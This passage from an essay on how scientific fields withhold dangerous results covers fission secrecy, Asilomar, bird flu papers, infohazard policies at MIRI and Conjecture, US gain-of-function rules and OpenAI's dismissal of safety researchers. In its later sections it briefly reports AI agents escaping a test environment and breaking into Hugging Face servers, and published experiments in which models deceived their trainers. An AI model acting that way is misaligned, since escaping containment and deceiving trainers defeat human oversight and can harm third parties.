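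This was less of a commitment than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues defined review as a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing, and a laboratory could hold that discussion and then publish everything. In the same survey, 84% said that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Respondents would therefore have accepted a norm of withholding a model, as OpenAI was then doing with GPT-2, much more readily than one of withholding the idea behind it.

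Both surveys are now old, and most of the people invited didn't reply. A newer survey, *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review But Are Concerned About Resubmission Bias* (2025), covered a different kind of openness. About 70% of respondents thought that releasing rejected papers with their authors' names could deter people from submitting poor AI-generated work. This suggests that researchers expect reputation to affect behaviour, but it doesn't show whether they would now withhold a dangerous result.

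### The catastrophic-risk community since 2010

Disclosure norms among effective altruists and rationalists grew largely out of people's dealings with one another, without anyone planning them. These communities had no equivalent of Breit's committee or the Asilomar conference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* discusses norms that emerge in this unplanned way.

One early ban on discussing an idea made the idea famous. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko described a future AI that might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped to create it. Yudkowsky, who ran the forum, deleted the post and banned discussion of the subject for several years.

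Most of the public discussion came later. Of the 58 posts about infohazards listed on LessWrong's topic page, only six date from before 2018, while 13 date from 2020. Convergence Analysis published its guidance in February 2020. That September Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), posted *Needed: AI infohazard policy*. Kosoy argued that research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable, and that researchers shouldn't each have to work out alone what to publish. Organisations might have their own policies, but as far as Kosoy knew they didn't share or coordinate them. Kosoy had no good answers yet but wanted to start a debate about how to recognise a result that should stay private, whom to consult and what to do with the result afterwards.

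In the discussion that followed, someone objected that it would be unwise to write such guidelines without the wider AI field. Kosoy replied that the wider field was the very group these results needed to be kept from. Kosoy's position is consistent, since a norm can hold in one group and not in another, but it limits what the norm can achieve. A few hundred alignment researchers can do little to keep a result secret if thousands of other AI researchers are looking for it and would happily publish it.

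Some organisations wrote rules for their own staff. MIRI, an AI safety institute in Berkeley, adopted nondisclosure by default in 2018, and Conjecture published its policy in 2022, which gave others a model to copy. Advice also spread privately through people such as Critch and Lewis, who encouraged researchers to talk to someone they trusted before publishing. Funders probably reinforced the caution. Much of the community's money came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, so a researcher with a reputation for carelessness had few other places to apply. But there is little public evidence of how often funders rejected applicants for this reason.

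None of this produced a common rule. In November 2022, two years after Kosoy's post, another LessWrong member was still asking what the best current policy was. In December 2023, Thane Ruthenis proposed that alignment researchers not pass on what they had learned from one another if it would be dangerous under other researchers' views of AI risk, even views they disagreed with. Three days later, someone posted a critique of the forum's whole concept of an infohazard. Readers' votes gave the proposal 70 points and the critique 75.

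Ruthenis's rule would make it safer to confide in a colleague. But it comes close to giving everyone a veto, so it would also suppress many harmless results.

The biosecurity community developed a general expectation of caution. Newcomers learned that they should be discreet, although senior people disagreed about what to withhold. Bicchieri describes how a norm can survive even when most people privately dislike it, because each of them wrongly assumes that the others support it. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*. It may explain some of the silence in biosecurity, but nobody has surveyed the community to find out. A survey could easily test this by asking members what they think people should withhold and what they believe other members think.

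### Why some norms took hold

The table separates the two attempts at secrecy about fission, because they had different results.

| Case | Who had to agree | Shared enemy | Competition for priority | Who could speak for the field | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, spring 1939 | A few laboratories in several countries | Nazi Germany, before the war | Intense; the plan offered dated manuscripts | Nobody | Failed within weeks |
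| Fission, from June 1940 | American physicists and editors | Nazi Germany, at war | Breit promised to record dates | A National Research Council committee | Held |
| Asilomar | Biologists using a new technique | None | Leading rivals stopped together | A National Academy of Sciences committee | Held until the conference replaced it |
| Bird flu experiments | A few dozen flu researchers | No specific one | Leading rivals stopped together | The researchers themselves | Held for about a year |
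| Bird flu redaction | Authors, journals and several governments | No specific one | Both papers waited | An American board that could only advise | Dropped after about three months |
| Catastrophic-risk community | A large, changing group | None | Varies | Nobody | Caution without a common rule |

The war was probably the largest single reason why the 1940 attempt to restrict publication of fission research worked. Breit's committee and the fall of France came within weeks of each other, so nobody can say how well the committee would have done in peacetime. But a shared enemy was not enough in 1939, when the first attempt failed even though the French were as alarmed by Hitler as Szilard was. Asilomar shows that scientists can also agree on restraint without a shared enemy.

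Small groups had an advantage, as the invented game predicts, but size alone doesn't explain the results either. Joliot refused even though his field was small enough for its leaders to write to one another. His team mainly lacked a message from someone it trusted.

Having someone who can speak for the field seems to matter most, provided that the people who must cooperate recognise that person's authority. The editors supported Breit, and the leading scientists signed Berg's letter. The NSABB had expertise and official standing, but it advised one government, and the research also concerned a Dutch laboratory, a British journal and countries where people were catching bird flu. Six cases are too few to settle this, and historians are more likely to write about a famous pause than about a quiet agreement that worked or a proposal that nobody answered.

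Researchers can protect one another's credit for being first, though they can't create a common enemy or easily shrink a field of thousands. An author today can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a paper, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but lets the author prove later that the paper existed on that date. This would establish who was first, as Szilard's unprinted manuscripts did, but without a journal's help. It would work only if colleagues, hiring committees and funders agreed to give credit for results that authors had withheld.

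## How disclosure norms are enforced

Giving researchers credit for withheld results makes it easier for them to keep quiet, but some will still want to publish. Colleagues can stop confiding in those researchers, and a forum can delete their posts. A funder can stop funding them, an employer can dismiss them, and a government can cut off their laboratory's grants or take them to court.

### Reputation

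Losing other people's trust is the least formal of these penalties. Conjecture published its infohazard policy in 2022 partly so that AI safety organisations with similar rules could share secrets. It acknowledged that trust between them rested mostly on the threat that a leaker's reputation would be "forever tarnished", but thought this was enough for the time being because alignment was a small field.

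In a small field, a leaker's next employer, co-author and grant reviewer may all have heard what they did, but colleagues first have to find out who was responsible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher gains 2 points by leaking a result and loses 20 if their reputation is ruined. The risk to their reputation deters them only if the chance of exposure is above 10%, and that chance may well be lower if thirty people knew the secret. A researcher who is about to leave the field might lose only 1 point, so even certain exposure wouldn't deter them.

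Lasting disgrace also discourages people from owning up. Someone who has accidentally told a stranger too much could warn colleagues in time to limit the damage, but probably won't if the warning would end their career.

A milder penalty is to tell people less next time. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef, who had found a serious flaw in Wi-Fi encryption, let the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system, patch it quietly before the embargo ended. He later called this a bad decision, because others could have discovered the flaw by studying the patch, and said he would tell OpenBSD about future flaws closer to the end of the embargo. He could impose this penalty without persuading the whole field that anyone had behaved badly, and he could reverse it. But it would give OpenBSD less time to protect its users, who had no part in the decision.

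### Moderation and Roko's basilisk

Forum moderators can enforce disclosure norms by removing posts. The best-known example is LessWrong's deletion of Roko's post about an AI that might punish people who hadn't helped create it.

Roko had imagined an extremely powerful and broadly benevolent AI that would want to have existed sooner, because every year of delay would cost lives it could have saved. The threat of punishment was supposed to make people who foresaw the AI work on building it. People who had never thought of this AI would be safe, because a threat can't influence someone who doesn't know about it. Reading the post was therefore supposed to put a person in danger, and the idea became known as "Roko's basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a look.

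The argument is very probably unsound, but if it were sound, the post would be an infohazard in the narrow sense that Yudkowsky later preferred, something that harms whoever learns it. Once the AI existed, it would have no obvious reason to punish people, because punishment couldn't change what they had already done. The argument therefore relies on a disputed kind of decision theory in which an agent carries out a threat because others predicted that it would. It also requires people in 2010 to have predicted the behaviour of a far more intelligent machine in some detail. And anyone who resolves to ignore such threats gives the machine no reason to make them.

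Yudkowsky also rebuked Roko angrily. He later explained that he had not accepted the argument, but was shocked that someone who thought he had discovered such a danger would promptly post it on the internet. He also worried that a better version might exist. A few readers reportedly had nightmares about the argument.

Copies of the post circulated despite Yudkowsky's ban on the subject, and in 2014 the magazine *Slate* called it "the most terrifying thought experiment of all time". In 2018, newspapers reported that Elon Musk and the musician Grimes had got together over a joke about it. The ban prevented LessWrong members who thought the argument was bad from explaining why on the forum, so most people heard about it from someone else.

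This is an example of the *Streisand effect*, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer for $50 million because his collection of 12,000 pictures of the Californian coast included one of her house. Before the lawsuit, the picture had six downloads, two of them by her lawyers. In the month after the case became known, more than 420,000 people visited the site.

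These stories probably make deletion look worse than it is. When a moderator quietly removes a post after twenty people have read it, journalists have nothing to write about, so the famous cases are nearly all failures. The Streisand effect also does more damage with ideas than with data, because a newspaper can fully explain Roko's idea in two sentences. If a moderator deleted instructions for making a virus, newspapers might report that someone had posted them but would be unlikely to print them.

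People had already read Roko's post, and Yudkowsky's anger suggested to them that it contained something worth fearing. A forum can avoid both problems by checking posts on a few named subjects before they appear and writing privately to the author. After publication, it has fewer options. Conjecture tells its staff to assume that anything they have made public will stay public. An employee who wants to make it secret again has to justify the change, and the company cites the Streisand effect as a reason for care.

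### What grantmakers can require

A grantmaker can set conditions before the research begins, when the researcher has most reason to accept them. It can ask for an assessment of possible misuse, a plan for publication, and notice before the researcher submits a paper to a journal. It can pay in instalments and withhold the next one if the researcher ignores the plan. Journals have much less influence, as the horsepox paper showed.

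A funder's power to enforce disclosure norms fades after the last payment, unless the researcher hopes for another grant. It also depends on the researcher having few other sources of money. Because Tonix paid for the horsepox synthesis, no public funder had a grant to withhold. By contrast, MIRI, the AI safety institute in Berkeley, relied heavily on one funder. Its annual update (MIRI, 2020) lists about $6.4 million of support received that year, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy, which could therefore have insisted on almost any disclosure rule.

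Funders can also make it easier for researchers not to publish. For example, they can extend the grant of a young scientist who has agreed to withhold an important result, much as Szilard proposed for young physicists.

A funder may want silence for bad reasons. In 1996 the drug company Apotex stopped trials that Nancy Olivieri was running in Toronto and threatened legal action if she told patients about a risk she believed she had found. One of her contracts had a confidentiality clause. An independent inquiry concluded in 2001 that she had been obliged to tell the patients. A confidentiality clause can be used to suppress a safety warning even if it doesn't mention safety, so a grantmaker that wants control over publication should include an exception for warning people at risk.

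### MIRI's nondisclosure by default

An employer can make secrecy the default. In MIRI (2018), a research update, the institute's director, Nate Soares, announced that most results would stay internal unless there was an explicit decision to release them, usually because release would bring a specific safety benefit. This reversed the practice at most institutions, where a paper comes out unless someone objects, and meant that results would stay unpublished when people were busy or undecided.

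MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how to make advanced AI pursue the goals people intend. Soares argued that it was hard to predict where such work would lead, and illustrated this with two ideas from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the largest and smallest value that each number in a calculation could have, which makes the answer more trustworthy but doesn't make computers faster. If MIRI's insights were like that, it would be best to spread them widely. Probability theory isn't enough by itself to recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of machine-learning programs that can. Insights of that sort might help other people build more powerful AI.

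Soares also thought the fear of finding something dangerous was slowing his colleagues down. They tended to avoid ideas whose consequences they hadn't worked out. In closed rooms and at closed retreats, where everyone knew nothing would get out, they reported thinking more freely. Under the new policy, they could tell a colleague about an idea straight away and consider its dangers only if they wanted to release it. They would also spend less time explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders, who he thought gained little from them.

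People rarely defend secrecy by arguing that it speeds up research, and there was little evidence for the claim. Retreats may be productive for other reasons, and MIRI later attributed much of their energy to being new and short. Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get useful criticism, work with people elsewhere who cared about the same problems, and show donors that the work deserved support. He called these drawbacks substantial but predicted that research would be significantly faster overall.

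Two years later, Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. He did not assess the secrecy policy, so his statement is not an admission that the policy failed.

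He said the work had moved too slowly, but he meant too slowly for the time he thought was left before advanced AI arrived, so his remark doesn't necessarily count against the predicted gain in speed. To judge the policy, an outsider would need to know how fast the project would have gone in the open, and there was little to compare it with. MIRI had begun the research in 2017 and announced the policy the following year. It published some other work but warned that this was unrepresentative.

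Outsiders also can't tell whether the policy kept anything dangerous out of circulation. If the project produced no powerful ideas, MIRI gave up outside criticism without protecting anything. Critics who had seen the theory in 2018 might have found a flaw and saved MIRI two years, or they might have misunderstood it, as Soares said readers of earlier papers often had. Some people argue more broadly that secrecy rules like this one lead to error and status-seeking. The feared loss of funding doesn't seem to have been severe, since MIRI had enough money in 2020 to skip its usual winter fundraiser.

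### How Conjecture keeps a secret

MIRI's announcement described a default for disclosing research. Conjecture's policy, which sorts projects into three levels, also explains how the company would decide who may know what and how it would respond to a leak.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to make the project more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Every project member and the company's infohazard coordinator agree to make it private |
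| Private | Particular groups, such as the whole company or another safety organisation | Every project member agrees, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves, before it becomes public |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing, though staff should still use discretion |

Each secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and which details they may discuss more freely. A member who wants to add someone to a secret project first consults the project leader, then gives everyone on the list a chance to object. The coordinator settles disagreements. Connor Leahy held this role, and the policy lists three successors in order. Staff should avoid putting secrets in writing where possible, but they should not pretend to have none. If asked directly, they should say that there are things the company doesn't discuss and explain why.

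Making a project secret is much easier than releasing it. Anyone can ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Release requires unanimity. Under the assumptions used earlier for the unilateralist's curse, each person has an 84% chance of recognising that a useful release is useful. Five project members and a separate coordinator would all recognise it about 35% of the time, and their agreement would only move the project from secret to private. Colleagues share opinions, so in practice they would agree more often, but the rule still favours secrecy, as the company intended.

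The case for written lists rests on Conjecture's calculation that 30 people have a 21% chance of all keeping quiet, assuming that each is 95% reliable and that they leak independently. If each is 99% reliable, the chance is 74%, and at 90% it is 4%. Conjecture's figures are correct, and they also show how little an organization can gain by hiring discreet people. For a 90% chance that all 30 keep quiet, each would have to be 99.65% reliable. With a list of five people who are each 95% reliable, the chance of no leak is already 77%.

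The calculation leaves out how long each person has to keep the secret. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping it for one year, five people have only an 8% chance of all keeping it for ten, so a short list mainly delays a leak. Conjecture also notes that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years.

The assumption that people leak independently is also doubtful. A burglar who copies the company's files gets every project at once, however short the lists are. Conjecture says it wrote the policy to prevent accidental leaks and would deal with spies separately. On the other hand, people who work in the same careful office may all be careful, which would make the chance that everyone keeps quiet higher than 21%.

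Conjecture asks employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements and immediately fires anyone who deliberately breaks the policy, including senior managers. But it encourages staff to report mistakes quickly so that it can improve the rules, and promises that nobody who raises a concern in good faith will lose their job unless the leak was especially serious. This is a sensible correction to a system based on disgrace, because the company can't contain a leak it doesn't know about.

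The policy's weak point is the coordinator, who knows every secret, helps decide what is secret, and judges whether a leak was deliberate. Leahy, the coordinator, was also the head of the company. He would have to explain his verdict to everyone who shared the secret, and his deputy would judge any accusation against him, perhaps with outside help. His reputation would also be at stake, as the policy notes, so even the formal procedure depends partly on informal enforcement.

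### Review at the large AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI also withhold research, but they have said less about how they decide. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce how much it published. Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it publishes safety research but generally not research that makes AI more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. Neither document explains who makes the decision or whether a researcher can appeal it.

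Commercial reasons for secrecy are hard to separate from safety reasons, because the same results often matter for both. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware and training method, citing both competition and safety. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. A delay of that length gives a company a long lead over rivals, but it makes little sense as a safety measure unless someone uses the time to prepare a defence.

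Outsiders can learn more from results that a company would handle differently depending on whether it cared about safety or competition. A company that cared only about competition would be willing to publish a dangerous finding with no commercial value, but would hide harmless findings that helped its rivals and evidence that its products misbehave. Anthropic has published experiments in which its models deceived the people training them, which suggests that its review doesn't suppress everything embarrassing. But Anthropic chose which experiments to publish, and outsiders don't know what it left out.

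### Law and public money

Governments sometimes try to stop a publication directly. In March 1979 the American government obtained a court order blocking the *Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case in September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. In 2012 the Dutch government made Ron Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his bird flu paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence. A court upheld the requirement the next year, but in 2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling without deciding whether the government had been right. Such measures restrict only one author or publisher, so they are of little use once somebody else has the same information.

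American governments have relied more on their power over research funding. In January 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) told researchers that the 2024 policy on dual-use research of concern would apply to their grants from 6 May (NIH 2025). On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House 2025), which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace that policy. Two days later NIH announced that it would stop accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and intended to suspend funding for current projects of that kind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement policy was due in early September 2025 but didn't appear until 20 July 2026.

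Anyone who breaks the terms of the White House order may lose their current federal funding immediately and be ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years. The government may also treat a scientist's violation as the employer's, so one laboratory could put a whole university's funding at risk. This gives universities a strong reason to supervise their scientists, and perhaps to forbid work that the rules allow.

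The order also requires recipients to agree that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The term comes from the False Claims Act, under which people who knowingly make false claims for federal money can owe three times what the government lost. A private person who sues on the government's behalf can receive a share of the money recovered, so a laboratory technician who knows that a form is false has a financial reason to report it.

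Under the 2026 policy, which ASPR hosts, the lead scientist states in writing whether a proposal is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research. An official at the university certifies the application. If the work might qualify, a university committee of at least five experts assesses it and a single federal review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year but doesn't have to audit any, so a false "no" has at most about a one-in-four chance of being audited in a given year.

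A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly produces a forbidden result must stop and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognise or report it can lead to the same five-year exclusion. As an invented example, suppose stopping costs a laboratory one year of funding and being caught after staying silent costs it six. A laboratory that cares only about money would stay silent if it thought the chance of being caught was below about 17%. A heavy penalty can't make up for weak detection. A funder could encourage more honest reports by promising to support a different project when a scientist stops voluntarily.

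These sanctions apply mainly to experiments, and the rules on disclosure are much weaker. The policy lists information hazards among the harms research might cause, and a scientist's plan for reducing risk can include limiting what is shared or warning journals before submission. But journals only "could consider" reviewing such papers more strictly, and authors need to describe their precautions only if a journal asks. The policy also doesn't prohibit research done entirely on computers, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. A scientist who worked out something dangerous from published data could therefore post it online without breaking the ban.

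Funding rules also have limited force over people who don't take the money. Universities that receive federal life-science money must report risky work even when others pay for it, but institutions without such money are only encouraged to adopt similar checks. The executive order called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days. More than a year later, the 2026 policy included only a plan for a working group to explore further measures. The government now won't fund recreating an extinct pathogen if the work could cause serious harm, but a private company could still pay a foreign university with no American grants to do it.

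At the start of December 2026, the system was still being set up. The policy called for the federal review body by 18 October and guidance from funding agencies by 17 November, although another passage gives the agencies until January. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told researchers that NIH was working with other agencies on how to apply the policy. Projects suspended under the 2025 order remain suspended until the guidance and the review system exist. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, counts 40 of these projects, about half on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

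The article also quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight of risky pathogen research. He thought the policy could be either too loose or too strict, depending on how officials applied it. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to deter all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and one of its officers told CIDRAP that the government should instead invest in safer facilities and training.

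Lipsitch's criticism is the most telling because he supports the policy's aim. Severe penalties need clear rules, because a scientist who can't predict whether officials will classify a harmless experiment as dangerous may abandon it to avoid a five-year penalty.

### The OpenAI dismissals

The same problem arises when an employer enforces confidentiality. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. The next day, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) said that they had allegedly shared sensitive information, some of it with an outside AI safety organisation. On 8 October the three published an open letter denying misconduct. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*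 (2026), the letter was addressed to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council.

OpenAI said on 9 October that it had "parted ways" with three safety researchers after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't describe the information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026).

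The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he had communicated with METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident, revealed in July, in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR published a detailed report on the incident in late August. Korbak said talking to METR was his job and nobody had given him further details. The letter said Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

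The two accounts are partly compatible. Someone can break a confidentiality rule to make AI safer, and a company can enforce the rule without objecting to that person's views. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is closer to the truth, because neither side has said exactly what the researchers shared. OpenAI may be unable to describe the information without revealing it, and confidentiality agreements may prevent the researchers from describing it.

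It is also unclear whether the dispute involved an infohazard. "Sensitive information" at an AI company could mean a training method that would help others build dangerous systems, a weakness that a hacker could use, a customer's data or an embarrassing email. Only some of these would harm the public if they got out. Conjecture's policy explicitly excludes information that would only damage the company's reputation or public relations.

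This case also differs from an ordinary leak because METR is an outside evaluator, which can investigate a company's failures only if employees tell it things the public doesn't know. If employees don't know what they're allowed to share, their safest course is to say as little as possible, and the evaluator may miss the problems the company most needs to fix. Bot Mutiny quotes a letter in which the researchers told OpenAI's safety bodies that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The researchers had just lost their jobs, so they are not neutral witnesses, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had judged their cases correctly, because their colleagues don't know what the three did wrong either.

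A company can enforce confidentiality with less of this effect by deciding beforehand what an evaluator may see and who may send it. Conjecture does this for individual secrets with its access documents. For an investigation like METR's, the document could name the people cleared to talk, the subjects they may discuss and someone who will answer questions about unclear cases within a day. It would also help if an investigator outside the employee's chain of management decided whether a breach had occurred. OpenAI could still dismiss someone who ignored such rules, and could tell the remaining staff which rule the person broke without repeating the secret.

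## Can outsiders check a claim that something is too dangerous to share?

When a researcher withholds a result, outsiders can't check it for mistakes, so they can't tell whether it is true. They can't judge the danger either, because a technique that doesn't work is rarely much use to an attacker. For instance, nobody outside MIRI knows whether the results it kept private were worth protecting. Researchers who withhold a result may not know either, since people often learn that an idea is wrong only when someone else criticises it.

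### Millidge's argument

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who had worked at Conjecture, argued in 2023 that people in AI safety call far too many ideas infohazards. He distrusts most claims that an idea is dangerous, but he accepts that some ideas are, and thinks that someone who found a way to make training a hundred times faster should generally not share it.

Millidge's first premise is that claiming an idea is too dangerous to share brings status, because the person seems both clever enough to have found something powerful and responsible enough to keep quiet about it. The second is that nobody can refute a claim about an idea they haven't seen, and the third is that people lose nothing by exaggerating. If all three hold, people will make these claims too often, whether they are sincere or cynical. Millidge compares the result to a market in which nobody can bet against an overpriced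 stock.

He adds that people who think they have found something dangerous rarely check whether it is new or whether it works. A thorough literature search is tedious, and it seems pointless for an idea they don't intend to pursue. Testing the idea would mean doing the kind of work their colleagues disapprove of. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher has 20 ideas that would be dangerous if they worked, but only one works and it has already been published. If the researcher checked none of them, they could go on believing they had found 20 new dangerous ideas, when checking them all would have taught them that such ideas are hard to find.

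Millidge says this matches his experience. People often told him they had a very dangerous idea, and when they later explained it, he recognised something that had been in the machine-learning literature for years, with mixed results. Even an idea missing from the literature may not be new, because students can rarely publish failed attempts.

Millidge is only one insider, and he gives no names, numbers or examples, although he could have cited a few of the published papers without revealing much. He also heard only the secrets that people were willing to tell him, and they may have guarded better ones more closely. One biosecurity expert, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed anonymously, similarly reports being "generally pretty unimpressed" by confidential information from colleagues. Two accounts from different fields are enough to take the problem seriously but not to say how common it is.

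The third premise is the weakest, because secrecy can hurt the person keeping it. A junior researcher who can't show anyone their work will find it harder to get the next job. A senior one already has a reputation and can gain from hinting at secrets without having to prove anything. Millidge's argument therefore applies best to senior people, who often also decide what counts as dangerous. The same biosecurity expert thinks that a few people have gained a lot of power in the field through concerns about infohazards. When the expert could check these people's reasoning on other subjects, the expert found too many mistakes to trust them that much.

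### Four conditions for a justified claim

Millidge would let people call an idea an infohazard only if they have strong evidence that:

1. it advances AI capabilities substantially, by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference;
2. it works in practice on real systems at scale;
3. machine-learning researchers don't already know about it;
4. it has no bearing on safety, so publishing it would only make AI more capable.

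The third condition is the easiest to defend because anyone can search the literature without revealing much, and the search would catch the mistake Millidge saw most often.

The second condition is too strict. Another alignment researcher replied that the first rockets would have performed worse than the aeroplanes of their day, and for a long time wouldn't have flown at all, even though each new component was progress. A step towards a new kind of AI might likewise improve nothing at first. Millidge was writing only about AI. In biology this condition would be reckless, because nobody should make a dangerous virus to prove that the recipe works.

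The fourth would exempt nearly all alignment research, since almost every result in the field bears somewhat on safety. The same critic preferred to ask whether other researchers would eventually find and publish the idea. If they would, the discoverer can work on something else until then, and loses little if the idea turns out to be wrong.

How much harm a leak does also depends on how a field advances. Millidge thinks progress comes from many people building on one another's work. In his view, a small circle of trusted insiders would get more requests than it could handle, and most of the insights the field needs would come from people outside the circle. In *the problem with infohazards as a concept*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, one commenter replied that a few compact ideas open up a field and everyone else then applies them.

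The commenters argued about Claude Shannon, who published the founding work of information theory in the 1940s. One thought that nobody else had been close to his central results. Another pointed out that the main practical use, error-correcting codes, needed digital computers, which had only just appeared, so other engineers would soon have invented such codes. If both are right, then without Shannon, engineers might have had workable codes almost on time and the theory much later. So hiding a deep insight may delay its use or misuse by less than the discoverer expects.

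### Advice without reasons

In biosecurity, the complaint is more about dependence than status. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* (2023), a forum post also titled *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, says that Open Philanthropy effectively controlled all efforts to bring effective altruists into the field. The foundation's staff were especially cautious about infohazards and had too little time to explain their thinking, which is one reason newcomers deferred to their seniors. The author held a scholarship from the foundation, so publishing the criticism carried some risk, which makes it more credible.

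Secrecy also makes it hard to give policy advice. The post gives the example of stockpiling powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a mask or hood. At $500 each, enough for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion. They last about five years, so maintaining the stockpile would cost roughly $8 billion a year. To justify that, an adviser has to argue that a pandemic could be bad enough to need the respirators and that they would work against it. An official who hears only that there are secret reasons can't compare the stockpile with other uses of the money.

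One commenter suggested giving officials the least hazardous argument that supports a policy. Natural pandemics are enough to justify stockpiling basic protective equipment, and laboratory accidents justify developing better equipment, so advisers seldom need to mention terrorists. This is good advice when the public argument is sufficient. But suppose natural pandemics would justify spending $4 billion, and an adviser asks for $40 billion because of a threat they won't describe. The official can check the case for only a tenth of the money, and may not realise there is another reason for the request.

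David Thorstad, a philosopher who thinks effective altruists exaggerate biological risks, met the same difficulty as a sceptic. Senior people told him that they couldn't explain the danger in detail because doing so would be hazardous. By his account, they also refused when he suggested that they take their concerns to a government health agency or the CIA for an independent assessment. One admitted to understanding why he couldn't believe them. It is reasonable to refuse to tell a sceptical blogger, but refusing to tell any independent expert is much harder to defend, because then nobody outside the group can correct its mistakes.

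Other replies suggest that infohazards are blamed for too much of the secrecy. The head of biosecurity grantmaking at Effective Giving, which advises donors, wrote that the organisation could be far more open without revealing anything dangerous, but was held back by the time needed to write things up, the risk of upsetting future donors, and public relations. Another expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours says that people avoid accusing countries of having biological weapons mostly because they want to work with those countries later. Outsiders who are told that something is an infohazard can therefore usefully ask whether the information would help an attacker or only annoy someone.

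There is little evidence that secrecy has damaged the field's reputation. A mentor quoted in the post said that unexplained advocacy was already causing a backlash against effective altruists. When a later commenter asked for examples, another linked to several but described them as suspicion or criticism rather than a backlash. The commenter who had asked thought that at least one of the critics disagreed mainly about how much attention very unlikely disasters deserve, which more openness about the details wouldn't settle.

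### Why a refusal may have to go unexplained

The strongest defence of withholding a result is that researchers can usually publish it later, but can't undo its release. If several people hold the same result, one person's misjudgement is enough to release it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, a manual for newcomers last updated in May 2024, Bakerlee and Alexanian try to estimate how much risk releasing something too early would add. They imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. If nobody reveals it now, it will become widely known in ten years, so the world will be exposed for 20. Revealing it today would extend that to 30 years, a 50% increase. They conclude that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk.

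That figure looks too high. If the design accounts for 5% of the total risk, increasing that part by half raises the total by 2.5%, for example from 10% to 10.25%. In a catastrophe that killed 100 million people, that increase would still mean 250,000 expected deaths, so the case for caution still holds. But readers can correct the figure only because Bakerlee and Alexanian published their reasoning. A funder could rely on the same mistake in a secret threat assessment for years.

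A second defence is that even explaining a refusal may give the secret away. One of the experts told 80,000 Hours that in the early 1940s, the fact that an atomic bomb was possible was among the most closely guarded secrets. Suppose a journalist asks a laboratory whether it is withholding work on each of ten techniques. If it says no to nine and declines to comment on the tenth, the journalist learns which technique to investigate. To protect the tenth, the laboratory has to decline to comment on all ten, which looks evasive even though nine are harmless.

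Both arguments are good reasons not to explain a secret to everyone, but much weaker reasons not to explain it to one independent expert who can keep it. Silence can also do permanent damage. A forum commenter gives the example of C, a programming language that lets a faulty program read or overwrite the wrong part of a computer's memory. Persuading its designers to prevent this at the start would have been fairly easy. Now an enormous amount of software depends on C and would be hard to replace.

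Secrecy sometimes shuts out the people guarding against the danger. According to another expert in the same collection, the government tells the companies that screen DNA orders about only some of the sequences it considers dangerous. A complete list would be useful to an attacker, so the government has a reason to withhold it. But a company that doesn't know a sequence is dangerous may sell it to an attacker.

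### Publishing after notice to the government

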